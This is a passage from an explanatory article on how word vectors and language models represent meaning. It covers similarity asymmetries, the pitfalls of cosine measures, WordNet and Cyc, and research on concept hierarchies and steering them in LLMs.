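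The method also ranks cases less obvious than whales and mice. *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the study, removed the ten most extreme words from each combination that had worked, and the median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Simple closeness to a word like "large" does not explain the result either. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation dropped to 0.06. The useful information is in the difference between two vectors, as it is in analogies.

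The press release by Wolpert (2022), *Can computers understand complex words and concepts?*, answers its own question with "Yes, according to research", which goes well beyond what the experiment showed. The results show that vectors built from text contain a good deal of what people know about size, danger and gender. But the researchers used their own understanding of opposites such as "large" and "small" to choose which line to look at, so the system did not have to work out that size was the relevant quality.

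### Tversky's objection

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity as people judge it does not behave like distance. A distance, like a cosine, is the same in either order, but people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky and Itamar Gati asked two groups to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20, with each group seeing the pairs in only one order. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first, according to *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

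Tversky explained this with features instead of distances. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b increases with the features they share and decreases with the features that only one of them has:

s(a, b) = θ × (shared) − α × (only a) − β × (only b)

The weight α is larger than β because people attend more to the thing they are asked about. Suppose a person knows three features that the two countries share, one that belongs only to North Korea and ten that belong only to China. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 5 − 0.1 = −2.1.

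Distances also have to obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Angles between vectors obey it too. Suppose "asteroid" and "belt" have a cosine of 0.87, which is an angle of 30 degrees, and so do "belt" and "buckle". The angle between "asteroid" and "buckle" is then at most 60 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.5, even though people see hardly any connection between asteroids and buckles. Training cannot lower that cosine below 0.5 while the other two stay fixed.

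In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and colleagues tested both points on word associations from about 6,000 people, who had written down the first word that came to mind for each cue word they saw. *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) reports that in more than 85% of the pairs examined in the 2007 study, one word brought the other to mind at least ten times as often as the reverse. The data also contained many chains like asteroid, belt and buckle, in which neighbouring words are strongly associated but the first and last are barely associated at all. Latent semantic analysis could not reproduce either pattern.

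Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated the tests with word2vec and GloVe. The cosines correlated weakly with the strength of people's word associations (0.16 to 0.25, depending on the method and training text). The cosines also satisfied the triangle inequality, as cosines necessarily do.

This evidence is about association, and "asteroid" and "belt" are associated without being similar. It is therefore less direct evidence against cosine as a measure of similarity than the country ratings are. Lake and Murphy add that how often words and things occur together strongly affects associations, so a test of association measures more than meaning.

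### Replies to Tversky

One reply is that nothing forces us to compare vectors by their cosine. Nematzadeh and colleagues used the same vectors to calculate the probability that one word brings up another:

P(w₂ | w₁) = exp(w₂ · w₁) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · w₁)

The numerator is the same in both directions, but the denominator adds up the values for w₁ with every word in the vocabulary. Suppose the numerator is 10 for "North Korea" and "China", and the denominator is 20 for "North Korea" and 200 for "China", which has many more close neighbours. Then the probability of "China" given "North Korea" is 0.5, while the probability of "North Korea" given "China" is only 0.05.

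Symmetric dot products can therefore produce asymmetric predictions, but how well these match people's judgements depends on the vectors. The correlation between the model's asymmetries and people's was 0.20 for the largest word2vec model and 0.48 for the largest GloVe model. The formula also limits which asymmetries the model can predict. The ratio between the two directions is always one word's total divided by the other's, so all the predicted asymmetries depend on a single number for each word, and people's asymmetries need not follow this pattern.

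Conditional probability did not solve the problem with triangles. When the first two links were strong, the vectors still gave no triples with a very weak third link, but a topic model did. A topic model describes each word by how probable it is under various topics, so "belt" can belong to one topic with "asteroid" and another with "buckle". The model also matched people's asymmetries at 0.49 after training on only about eight million words. Plain co-occurrence counts reproduced the weak third links too, which suggests that the text contained the information and compressing it into vectors removed it.

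Contextual vectors offer another solution, because "belt" can have a different vector in each pair. Rodriguez and Merlo put pairs of words into sentences such as "A is similar to B" and took BERT's vectors from those sentences. They used 12,664 chains of three words, of which only 263 had a recorded association between the first and last words. At stricter thresholds for counting two words as similar, BERT's vectors left the first and last words unconnected in most of the chains without a recorded association, although they still connected them too often. The cosine still obeys the triangle inequality, and the apparent violations arise because each pair gets its own vectors.

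The same method gave asymmetric similarities for countries. For 16 of 21 pairs, the cosine was at least as high when the less prominent country came first, as in people's judgements. When "is essentially" replaced "is similar to", the number fell to 12, about what chance would give. Rodriguez and Merlo did not find human-like asymmetries for words in general.

Uprety and colleagues prompted eight language models, including GPT-4, with Tversky and Gati's task, using three wordings and four randomness settings. Fewer than ten of the 96 combinations both showed a statistically significant order effect in the human direction and showed no such effect when both orders appeared in one prompt. At the threshold they used, about five order effects would be expected by chance. The study therefore gives little reason to think these models share the human tendency.

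Tversky found that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, whereas the angle between two word vectors is the same in either order. This is a strong objection to treating the angle as a theory of how people judge similarity. It is a weaker objection to the claim that vectors hold knowledge about words, since a model can use the same vectors in ways that are not symmetric. It is also not obvious that models should reproduce the asymmetry, because a model that gives both orders the same rating may know everything a person knows about the two countries.

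### When the measure itself misleads

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that what a model has learned does not always determine the cosine similarity between its embeddings.

Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every word vector and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by three, the dot product of each word with each context stays the same. For example, the context vector (6, 2) becomes (2, 2). Its dot product with the first word is 6 + 2 = 8 before the change and 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 after it, and its dot product with the second word is 6 − 2 = 4 both times. The model's predictions from these products are therefore unchanged. But the word vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 =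 0.8, so two words that seemed unrelated now look very similar.

Whether this can happen depends on the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. Steck and colleagues studied simple linear models of the kind that recommend films, which have vectors for users and items instead of words and contexts. Such models usually include a penalty for large numbers, to keep them from fitting chance patterns in the data. If the penalty applies to the product of the two tables of vectors, any such rescaling leaves the objective unchanged, because the product stays the same. One extreme choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each table separately, rescaling changes the penalty, and the cosines are unique.

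The basic word2vec objective has no such penalty and depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so it allows rescaling too. The random starting numbers and the details of training then determine which of the equivalent solutions we get. The tests above show that the resulting cosines match human ratings fairly well in practice, but researchers have to check this for each set of vectors. Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. One of their remedies is to compare the model's predictions for two items instead of the items' vectors, since rescaling doesn't change the predictions.

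Word frequency distorts cosines as well. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". People had judged whether the word meant the same in both. The researchers compared BERT's two vectors for the word and found that a cosine cutoff of 0.8 best separated "same" from "different". Among the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% had cosines above the cutoff. Common words tend to have more senses, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for this. They found that the contextual vectors of common words are more spread out, so two uses with the same meaning can be far apart.

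Analogy tests search for the word nearest to, for example, king − man + woman, but exclude those three words as answers. Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. Across a standard set of analogies, the nearest word was then the one in the position of "king" 93% of the time and the one in the position of "woman" another 5%. The subtraction and addition usually move the vector too little to bring it nearer to another word than to the one it started from.

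Linzen also tried answering with the nearest neighbour of "king" or its counterpart, ignoring the other two words. This was right 70% of the time for plurals, such as "banana" and "bananas", so success on plurals may show only that singulars and plurals are close together. The arithmetic adds more in other categories. Its overall accuracy was 60% in one set of vectors, 36 percentage points higher than using the nearest neighbour alone. Reversing the question usually lowered accuracy, although the difference between the two vectors has the same size in both directions. For American cities and states, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%, probably because each state has many cities.

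Vector arithmetic fails for some other relations. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) collected ratings of how similar the relationships in two word pairs were, for more than 5,000 comparisons. The cosine between vector differences predicted the ratings best for relations like soldier and gun, but failed completely for synonyms and for opposites such as "old" and "young". People's ratings also depended on order. They rated the comparison of "angry : smile" with "exhausted : run" 4.76 out of 7 on average, but 2.36 when the pairs came in the opposite order. Order had a significant effect in 77 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

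### What a theory of word meaning has to explain

Even a perfect match with human similarity ratings would cover only a small part of what people do with words. Lake and Murphy illustrate the rest with a family dinner. Someone says, "That knife is dirty," and another person fetches a clean knife, not a spoon. The first person then says, "I was hoping for a butter knife," and everyone understands that this is a short, blunt knife for spreading butter. A parent tells the children that forks go on the left, and they may remember this the next time they set the table.

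From cases like these, Lake and Murphy derive five things that a theory of word meaning must explain:

- how people describe what they perceive and understand such descriptions
- how they choose words to fit their desires, goals and plans
- how they respond appropriately to instructions and requests
- how they produce and understand new combinations of words
- how they change their beliefs about the world because of what they hear or read

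Similarity alone helps with none of these. To call an animal a goat, a speaker has to know what goats look like, not just that "goat" is close to "sheep". Lake and Murphy make the same criticism of a theory from the 1950s that placed words on three scales, from good to bad, strong to weak and tense to relaxed. A person could know a word's exact position on all three without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb.

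Lake and Murphy concluded in 2021 that systems such as word2vec, BERT and GPT-2 modelled word similarity fairly well but fell short on the abilities they listed. Today's chatbots follow instructions, describe photographs and interpret phrases they have never seen, so the list no longer separates people from machines as clearly. But a chatbot uses its entire network to do these things, and a table of cosines taken from it could do none of them. The list is therefore a better argument against equating meaning with similarity than against the possibility that a model understands.

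### Which features of human concepts models recover

Recent studies often ask a model the questions that psychologists ask people, instead of comparing vectors. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words. Some scales had no direct link to the senses, such as how exciting a thing is or how easily people can imagine it. Others measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, such as smell, or through actions with a part of the body, such as the torso. The researchers checked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's about as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other.

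The models reached the human level in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales without a direct link to the senses, 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on scales for bodily action. All six successes on the sensory and action scales came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues call this a systematic divergence and take it to show the limits of learning from language alone.

GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images, which complicates the comparison. They matched people better on scales related to vision, which fits the idea that models fall short because they lack sensory experience. But Gemini did not reach the human level on any sensory or bodily scale, so learning from images was not enough. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts.

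Such a gap does not prove that the information is absent from text, because a model may have it and still rate words badly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. If a modest number of examples can close much of the gap, the original model may have had a good deal of information about how people experience things but been unable to apply it to the rating scale. But the ratings came from people with bodies, so the training may also have supplied what the text lacked.

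The results may also depend on how researchers ask the question. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports two experiments in which 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier studies. The gap between the models and people was large and consistent. By contrast, ratings from the models that Xu and colleagues tested correlated strongly with people's ratings on most scales that were not directly linked to the senses. One possible reason is that a rating question specifies which quality to consider, much as researchers did in semantic projection by choosing "small" and "large". To list properties, a person or model has to decide what matters about the concept.

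Earlier models were also less consistent than people from one task to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used three methods from psychology to work out how people and models organize concepts. The human results were much the same whatever the method, culture or language. Each model result resembled the human one fairly well, but a single model's results agreed less with one another. A good match with people on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model has the same concepts.

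### Which form of the account the tests support

The weak form holds on average. Cosines predict human ratings well enough to be useful, but they predict relatedness better than strict similarity, and they do worse with opposites and very common words. The middle form also has support, which cosines alone could not provide. Projection and model ratings both recover specific knowledge about words from systems trained mainly on text, but unevenly, and least well for knowledge about the senses and the body.

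The strong claim, that cosines determine meaning, is hard to defend. If it were true, the rescaling in Steck and colleagues' argument would change what words mean while leaving every prediction the same. A defender could answer that meaning depends on similarity between predictions, not vectors. The rescaling doesn't affect that version, but the defender would still have to explain how a degree of similarity could make "unnecessary" the opposite of "necessary", or make a puppy a kind of dog.

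## Hierarchies of concepts, written by hand and learned from text

Anyone who knows the words "puppy", "dog" and "animal" knows that puppies are dogs and dogs are animals, so puppies are animals, though most animals are not puppies. A similarity score does not show which concept includes the other, so it does not support this inference. Computer scientists have therefore often recorded such facts by hand as links between concepts. More recent studies look for the same hierarchies in vectors learned from text.

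### Semantic networks and reaction times

In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian wanted to give a program the general knowledge it would need to understand a newspaper. Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* describes his solution, a network of concepts with labelled links. An "is-a" link leads from "robin" to "bird" and another from "bird" to "animal". Other links attach properties to concepts, such as "can fly" to "bird" and "can eat" to "animal".

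Quillian stored each property once, with the most general concept that has it. To find out whether robins can eat, the program checks "robin", then "bird", and finds the answer at "animal". McClelland and Rogers, in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, point out that this saves space and lets knowledge generalize immediately. Given only that an oxynotel (an invented creature) is a bird, the program can infer that oxynotels fly and eat. Quillian stored exceptions with the more specific concept. "Ostrich" has its own link to "cannot fly", which the program finds before it reaches "bird".

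Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins proposed that human memory works this way. If it does, people should take longer to answer questions that require more steps. In 1969 they reported that people took about 75 milliseconds longer to confirm a sentence for each extra level it required, as in going from "A robin is a bird" to "A robin is an animal". The theory covered only true sentences, because people can reject "A shark plays basketball" for too many different reasons.

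Other results were harder to explain with the network. "Sparrow" and "penguin" are both one link away from "bird", yet people confirm that a sparrow is a bird more quickly than that a penguin is. They also rate sparrows as more typical birds, and they generally answer faster about typical members of a category. In 1973 Lance Rips and colleagues found that people were quicker to confirm that a dog is an animal than that it is a mammal, although "mammal" is closer to "dog" in the network.

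A rival theory explains these results without a tree by proposing that people store a list of features for each concept and compare the lists. A sparrow shares more features with a typical bird than a penguin does, so the comparison is faster for the sparrow. Robins count as animals because they have the features that all animals share, and the hierarchy is only implicit in the lists.

Familiar categories make it hard to choose between the theories, since someone may have memorized "whales are mammals" as a separate fact. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, avoided this problem by teaching people new categories. In one experiment, a hierarchy was hidden in the features of coloured shapes. Another used nested categories of artificial bugs, and a third taught a tree of new categories directly. The results of all three differed from the network's predictions.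 People's answers slowed as predicted only in a fourth experiment, where they had memorized pairs of invented category names. The researchers concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason through it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

People reason this way when they have no other information. If a friend gets a muffelet, and all you know is that it is a kind of dog, you won't be surprised to hear that it chewed her slippers. But most everyday knowledge about categories doesn't seem to depend on looking things up in a mental tree, so lacking such a tree would not make a language model's knowledge unlike a person's.

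### WordNet and Cyc

WordNet is a dictionary organized as a network, which researchers at Princeton University began building in the 1980s. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. A word with several senses, such as "bank", belongs to several synsets. Most noun synsets link to a hypernym, a more general term. The links from "owl" lead to "bird of prey", "bird", "vertebrate", "chordate" and "animal", and then to still more general terms. According to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page, version 3.0 contains 155,287 different words and phrases in 117,659 synsets, of which 82,115 are for nouns.

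A concept can have more than one parent, so the result is not quite a tree. WordNet puts "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,213 noun synsets with multiple parents. Every synset below one of these inherits the extra paths, so about 21,500 noun synsets, or 26%, have more than one path to the top.

McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond describe how programs use WordNet to calculate the similarity of two words by counting the links between them. Unlike a cosine, the links also show how the words are related. The number of links between "owl" and "bird" is the same in both directions, but the links lead upward only from "owl" to "bird".

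Conclusions drawn from explicit links are also guaranteed to be true if the links are true. If all owls are birds and all birds are animals, then all owls are animals, however unusual the owl. But if someone enters "dolphins are fish" by mistake, the program will derive every consequence of that mistake just as reliably.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a much more ambitious attempt to write down what people know. WordNet mostly records relations between word senses, while Cyc is meant to contain the common sense that writers leave unsaid. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how Cyc's staff found such facts. They took a sentence like "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked why readers know that the head is the horse's. Readers know this because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made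 the fact as general as they could ("animals have heads"), wrote it in a logical language and checked it against what Cyc already contained.

Building Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades and produced tens of millions of hand-written statements. It would have taken far longer without general rules. For example, 10,000 kinds of living things form about 50 million pairs, and in nearly every pair, nothing belongs to both kinds. Instead of entering each of these facts separately, the staff linked Cyc to the biological classification of species and added a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Cyc can then infer that no moose is a mouse, which a low cosine similarity between the vectors for "moose" and "mouse" would not establish.

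Storing each fact only once makes answers slow, since a program may have to follow dozens of links. Cyc therefore works out the chains for relations like this in advance and stores all the results, which takes up the space that Quillian wanted to save. It also has over 1,100 specialized reasoning programs. Its general reasoning program could in principle handle any question, but Lenat mentions in a footnote that it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row and that the team quietly switched it off.

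Exceptions are the other large problem. Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. Animals have one head, but a calf is occasionally born with two. Teachers sit for much of the day, but gym teachers don't, though a particular gym teacher might. Long arguments from such rules become unreliable. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Cyc deals with exceptions by collecting arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific ones.

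Some categories are in dispute, and more labour will not settle where they belong. James Hampton reported in 1982 that people agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but deny that car seats are furniture. Strict "is-a" links cannot represent all three opinions. Cyc can keep conflicting statements in separate contexts, such as what one group believes or what was true in a certain year, but someone still has to decide which context a question belongs to.

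### How vectors can show which concept is more general

As with Tversky's countries, the cosine between "bird" and "animal" is the same in either order, so it cannot show which term is more general, though the vectors themselves can still contain that information.

Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), "bird" is (1, 1) and "fish" is (1, −1). The first number stands for being an animal, and the second separates birds from fish. "Bird" and "animal" have a cosine of 0.71 in either order. But subtracting "animal" from "bird" gives (0, 1), which is at a right angle to "animal", while subtracting "bird" from "animal" gives (0, −1), which is at 135 degrees to "bird". So we can identify the parent by checking which of the two vectors is perpendicular to their difference.

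In this example, we could also use length to tell which concept is more specific. The vector for "bird" is longer than the vector for "animal" (1.41 against 1) because it has everything "animal" has and something extra. The length of real vectors also depends on factors such as how common a word is, so it is a less reliable guide.

A third method is to learn a map from children to parents. In the example, the map that replaces the second number with 0 turns both "bird" and "fish" into "animal". No map can do the reverse, because it would have to turn one vector into two. Ruiji Fu and colleagues showed in 2014 that a program can learn such maps for word2vec vectors, but the program needs known pairs to learn from, so people still supply part of the hierarchy.

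Anabalón and colleagues designed vectors to represent hierarchies of concepts. They give each concept a position in space and an extra number that behaves like time in physics. X can be a kind of Y only if X is later than Y by more than the distance between them. For example, "animal" could be at position 0 and time 0, "bird" at position 1 and time 2, "owl" at position 2 and time 4, and "fish" at position −1 and time 2. "Owl" is two units later than "bird" and only one unit away, so an owl can be a kind of bird. It is also two units later than "fish" but three units away, so an owl can't be a kind of fish.

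The rule is transitive. If "owl" passes with "bird" and "bird" passes with "animal", then "owl" passes with "animal", because the two time differences add up to more than the direct distance, which is never longer than a detour. Some unrelated concepts can also pass, so the program picks as the parent the candidate with the smallest gap, in a measure that combines time and distance, and then repeats the step. After the researchers had reduced each noun to a single path, this method recovered the hierarchy for all 82,115 nouns without error, using three numbers per concept. This is good evidence that vectors can hold a large hierarchy exactly, but the program learned from WordNet's own "is-a" pairs, so the result is not evidence that text alone provides one.

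### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

In *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, Rogers and McClelland report that infants first grasp only broad categories and learn subtler distinctions later. They also studied a neural network, originally David Rumelhart's, that learned to name the properties of plants and animals. It first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual kinds.

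In this network, each thing produces a pattern of activity in the middle of the network, and this pattern activates specific names, general names and properties together. Nobody gave the network a tree, and it has no node for "bird" linked to "animal". Murphy and colleagues note that typicality follows naturally, because a robin activates "bird" more strongly than a penguin does. They also note that the network offers no simple way to judge a sentence like "A robin is a fish", since its names are not linked to one another.

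*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains the order of learning with a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network's input identifies a thing, and its output is a prediction of that thing's properties. The network multiplies the input by one table of weights and the result by a second. After each example, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

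In a small version of their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals also move, the plants have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary and swimming for the salmon. Singular value decomposition, the method behind latent semantic analysis, splits a table of these items and their properties into patterns. The pattern for what all four share has a strength of 2.65, the one separating animals from plants has 1.73, and the one separating the canary from the salmon has 1.

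During training, the network has learned each pattern up to some level a, which starts near zero and rises to the pattern's full strength s. The level grows at a rate proportional to a × (s − a). Growth is slow while a is tiny, because the two tables of weights multiply each other's effect and both start small. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network needs about 1.7 times as long to learn to tell canaries from salmon as to tell animals from plants. With a single table of weights, the rate is proportional to s − a alone, and the network learns all the patterns at about the same time.

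The theory also predicts a temporary error during learning. Only the canary flies, so a network that has learned only what the four things have in common predicts flying at 0.25 for each. Once it separates animals from plants, its prediction for the salmon rises to 0.5, and it falls to 0 only when the network learns to distinguish the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children saying that worms have bones, which nobody can have taught them.

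This is a satisfying explanation of how a hierarchy can emerge gradually from separate experiences. But the researchers supplied a list of properties for each thing, which text does not provide, and the animals' shared properties already contained the hierarchy.

### Hierarchy from co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart show that counts of which words occur together can be enough. They measured how far apart pairs of nouns are in WordNet and how much more often than chance the words occur near each other, using a statistic close to PMI. "Tree" occurs with "plant" more than with "organism", for example. On average, the statistic falls roughly exponentially with distance, and their fitted curve for words d links apart is

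f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d).

The value is 0.57 for words one link apart, 0.17 for two and 0.05 for three, so each extra link divides it by about 3.4.

Now take a tree of seven words. "Organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". We can fill in a table of all the pairs from the curve, without using any real text, and calculate its strongest patterns, or components:

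| | First component (strength 3.47) | Second component (2.71) | One of two tied for third (1.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 |
| animal | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0 |
| flower | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0 |
| tree | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0 |
| bird | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0.71 |
| fish | 0.28 | −0.39 | −0.71 |

The second component separates plants from animals. The next one shown separates birds from fish, and another of equal strength separates flowers from trees. The broad distinction comes before the narrower ones because it involves six of the seven words, while each narrower one involves only two. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for any tree of this regular shape, provided the statistic is positive and always falls with distance.

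The similarities in the table do not show which of two terms is more general. "Bird" is two links from both "organism" and "fish", so its similarity to each is 0.17. The first component gives a hint, since its values are larger for the upper words than for the four at the bottom, but it barely separates "organism" from "plant".

To test the theory on real text, the researchers calculated word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 numbers each. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each top word and compared the leading components with the predicted ones. The match was much closer than when they shuffled the words, both for trees of cognitive concepts and for trees of living things.

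They then repeated the comparison with the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The model multiplies these vectors with its final contextual vector to score each possible next token. Plants again separated from animals before birds separated from fish.

These results make it hard to argue that a program needs a built-in tree to arrive at something like one. However, the tests were set up in ways that favored the theory. The researchers used WordNet to choose the words and arrange them in regular trees, left out words that had several of the senses they studied, and looked for components within each tree. Someone with only the vectors for an entire vocabulary would not know which 15 words to pick. The theory also describes averages, and individual pairs of words often depart from the curve. It does not yet explain how training a transformer leads to the same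 result.

Kiho Park and colleagues had offered a different explanation in 2025, based on using the vectors to change what a model says. In their account, moving a model's internal activity along a concept's direction should make the model more likely to express that concept without affecting unrelated ones. Moving from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model talks about, but not whether it talks about an animal. This works if the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "fish" is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", as in the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

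To test this, Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each concept from the words below it in WordNet, so the vector for "bird" came from words for particular kinds of bird. They then subtracted a parent concept's vector from its child's and measured the angle between the result and the parent's vector. The angle was close to 90 degrees for real pairs and far from 90 degrees when they used the wrong parents.

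Nava and Wyart ran the same test on vectors they had calculated from the exponential curve, without using a language model, and the angles were again close to 90 degrees. The right angles therefore don't show that training shaped the vectors for the sake of control. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their experiments support only the weaker conclusion that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce it. Training could still strengthen a pattern that helps to predict the next token, and testing whether a model uses the pattern requires an intervention.

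### Reading a model's categories and changing them

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, carried out such interventions on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used five hierarchies, covering places, people, organizations, living things and research topics. Unlike Park and colleagues, they could include names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", because they worked with contextual vectors from the models' middle layers.

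For a text like "Tokyo is part of", the researchers approximated how the model gets from its vector for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to its vector for "Japan" in a later one. They used a linear map, which only multiplies and adds. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gave a direction that marks things as part of Japan. To find the parent of a new place, they chose the direction that had the largest dot product with the place's vector. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. They tested only facts that the model got right in multiple-choice questions.

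On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, this method found the right parent 75% of the time. A standard linear classifier was right 55% of the time, and averaging the vectors of each parent's children was right 40% of the time. Shuffling the parents in the test reduced accuracy to below 2% in all four models, so the method was doing more than distinguishing countries from cities.

The intervention subtracted the direction for the real parent and added the one for another. With "Paris", for instance, it would subtract "part of France" and add "part of Germany". On Llama 3.1 8B, this made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. The new parent became the model's first choice among all the options in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the change.

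Reading and steering did not always go together. On the examples that all four models got right, the scores for two of them were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, reading | Llama 3.1 8B, steering | Qwen3 14B, reading | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
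| Living things | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For living things, the researchers could read the parent from Alibaba's Qwen3 14B slightly better than from Llama, but could change it only 12% of the time. A linear map can find the information in Qwen, though the model's predictions seem to depend mostly on something else. Qwen may represent the same relation in a nonlinear way that this kind of intervention doesn't affect.

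These models don't seem to have a single direction that leads from a concept to its parent category. One map for all five hierarchies still identified parent concepts in Llama with 66% accuracy, but its steering score was only 0.36. When Sakata and colleagues used a map from one hierarchy on another, steering often failed almost completely. Even so, concepts were arranged similarly in each hierarchy, with higher categories set apart from the things below them.

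### Whether the categories fit together

A hierarchy is most useful when changing one fact has the right consequences for the others. If Tokyo were in France, it would be in Western Europe and in Europe, but if it were in China, it would still be in Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested for this by changing only the country and asking separately about the region and the continent.

In one successful case, they changed Tiberias's country in the model from Israel to Morocco, and the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across all the places tested on Llama 3.1 8B, when all three levels should have changed, the country changed 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. When only the country should have changed, the region and the continent each stayed the same 85% of the time.

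This method produced the required changes more often than the two simpler methods did, although averaging was slightly better at leaving the region and the continent unchanged (87%). A program that follows links would change the continent only as a consequence of changing the country. In Llama, however, the continent changed about twice as often as the country, so in many cases the model must have moved a city to another continent without moving it to the intended country. The researchers say that their results do not establish that the edit rewrites a complete tree.

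Reading the categories one level at a time also gave inconsistent results. The method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group that contains whales, but then placed it among the fish. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. Since the test included only facts that the model had answered correctly, some of these errors probably come from the linear method rather than the model's knowledge. Still, they show that a method with a good average score can contradict the hierarchy, whereas under WordNet's links every cetacean is also a mammal.

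A word's category can also depend on context. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, and WordNet can record both, but a model has to apply the one that fits the sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared the vectors for about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in prompts about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Changing the prompt moved each word's vector in its own direction, and the directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. Different models moved the vectors in related ways. Hu and colleagues also found that co-occurrence statistics could not fully account for the similarities between models' representations, so the theory that works for fixed vectors may explain only part of what happens in context.

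A model can learn a hierarchy of concepts without anyone writing it in, and some models use what they have learned. But the correct answers used to judge them come from WordNet and similar collections, which people wrote. If a model groups concepts differently from WordNet, it may be wrong, or it may reflect how people talk. Few people who know that owls are animals think of them as chordates, so a model that skipped that level might resemble an ordinary speaker more closely than WordNet does.

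### The case for combining the two

Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy system needs both knowledge written by hand and knowledge learned from text. Language models can talk about almost anything, but Lenat and Marcus consider the models' answers plausible rather than dependable. Cyc can list every fact and rule behind an answer and where each came from, but it knows too little and handles ordinary English less well than language models do.

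One of Lenat and Marcus's proposals is to have language models and Cyc check each other. We should be suspicious if a model outputs a claim that Cyc can find no argument for, or if Cyc derives something unlike anything people have written. Another proposal is to have Cyc generate millions of obvious statements for models to learn from. People rarely write that cats can breathe, or that everyone believes they can, because readers would find it strange to be told. Lenat and Marcus report that ChatGPT answered wrongly when they asked it whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe.

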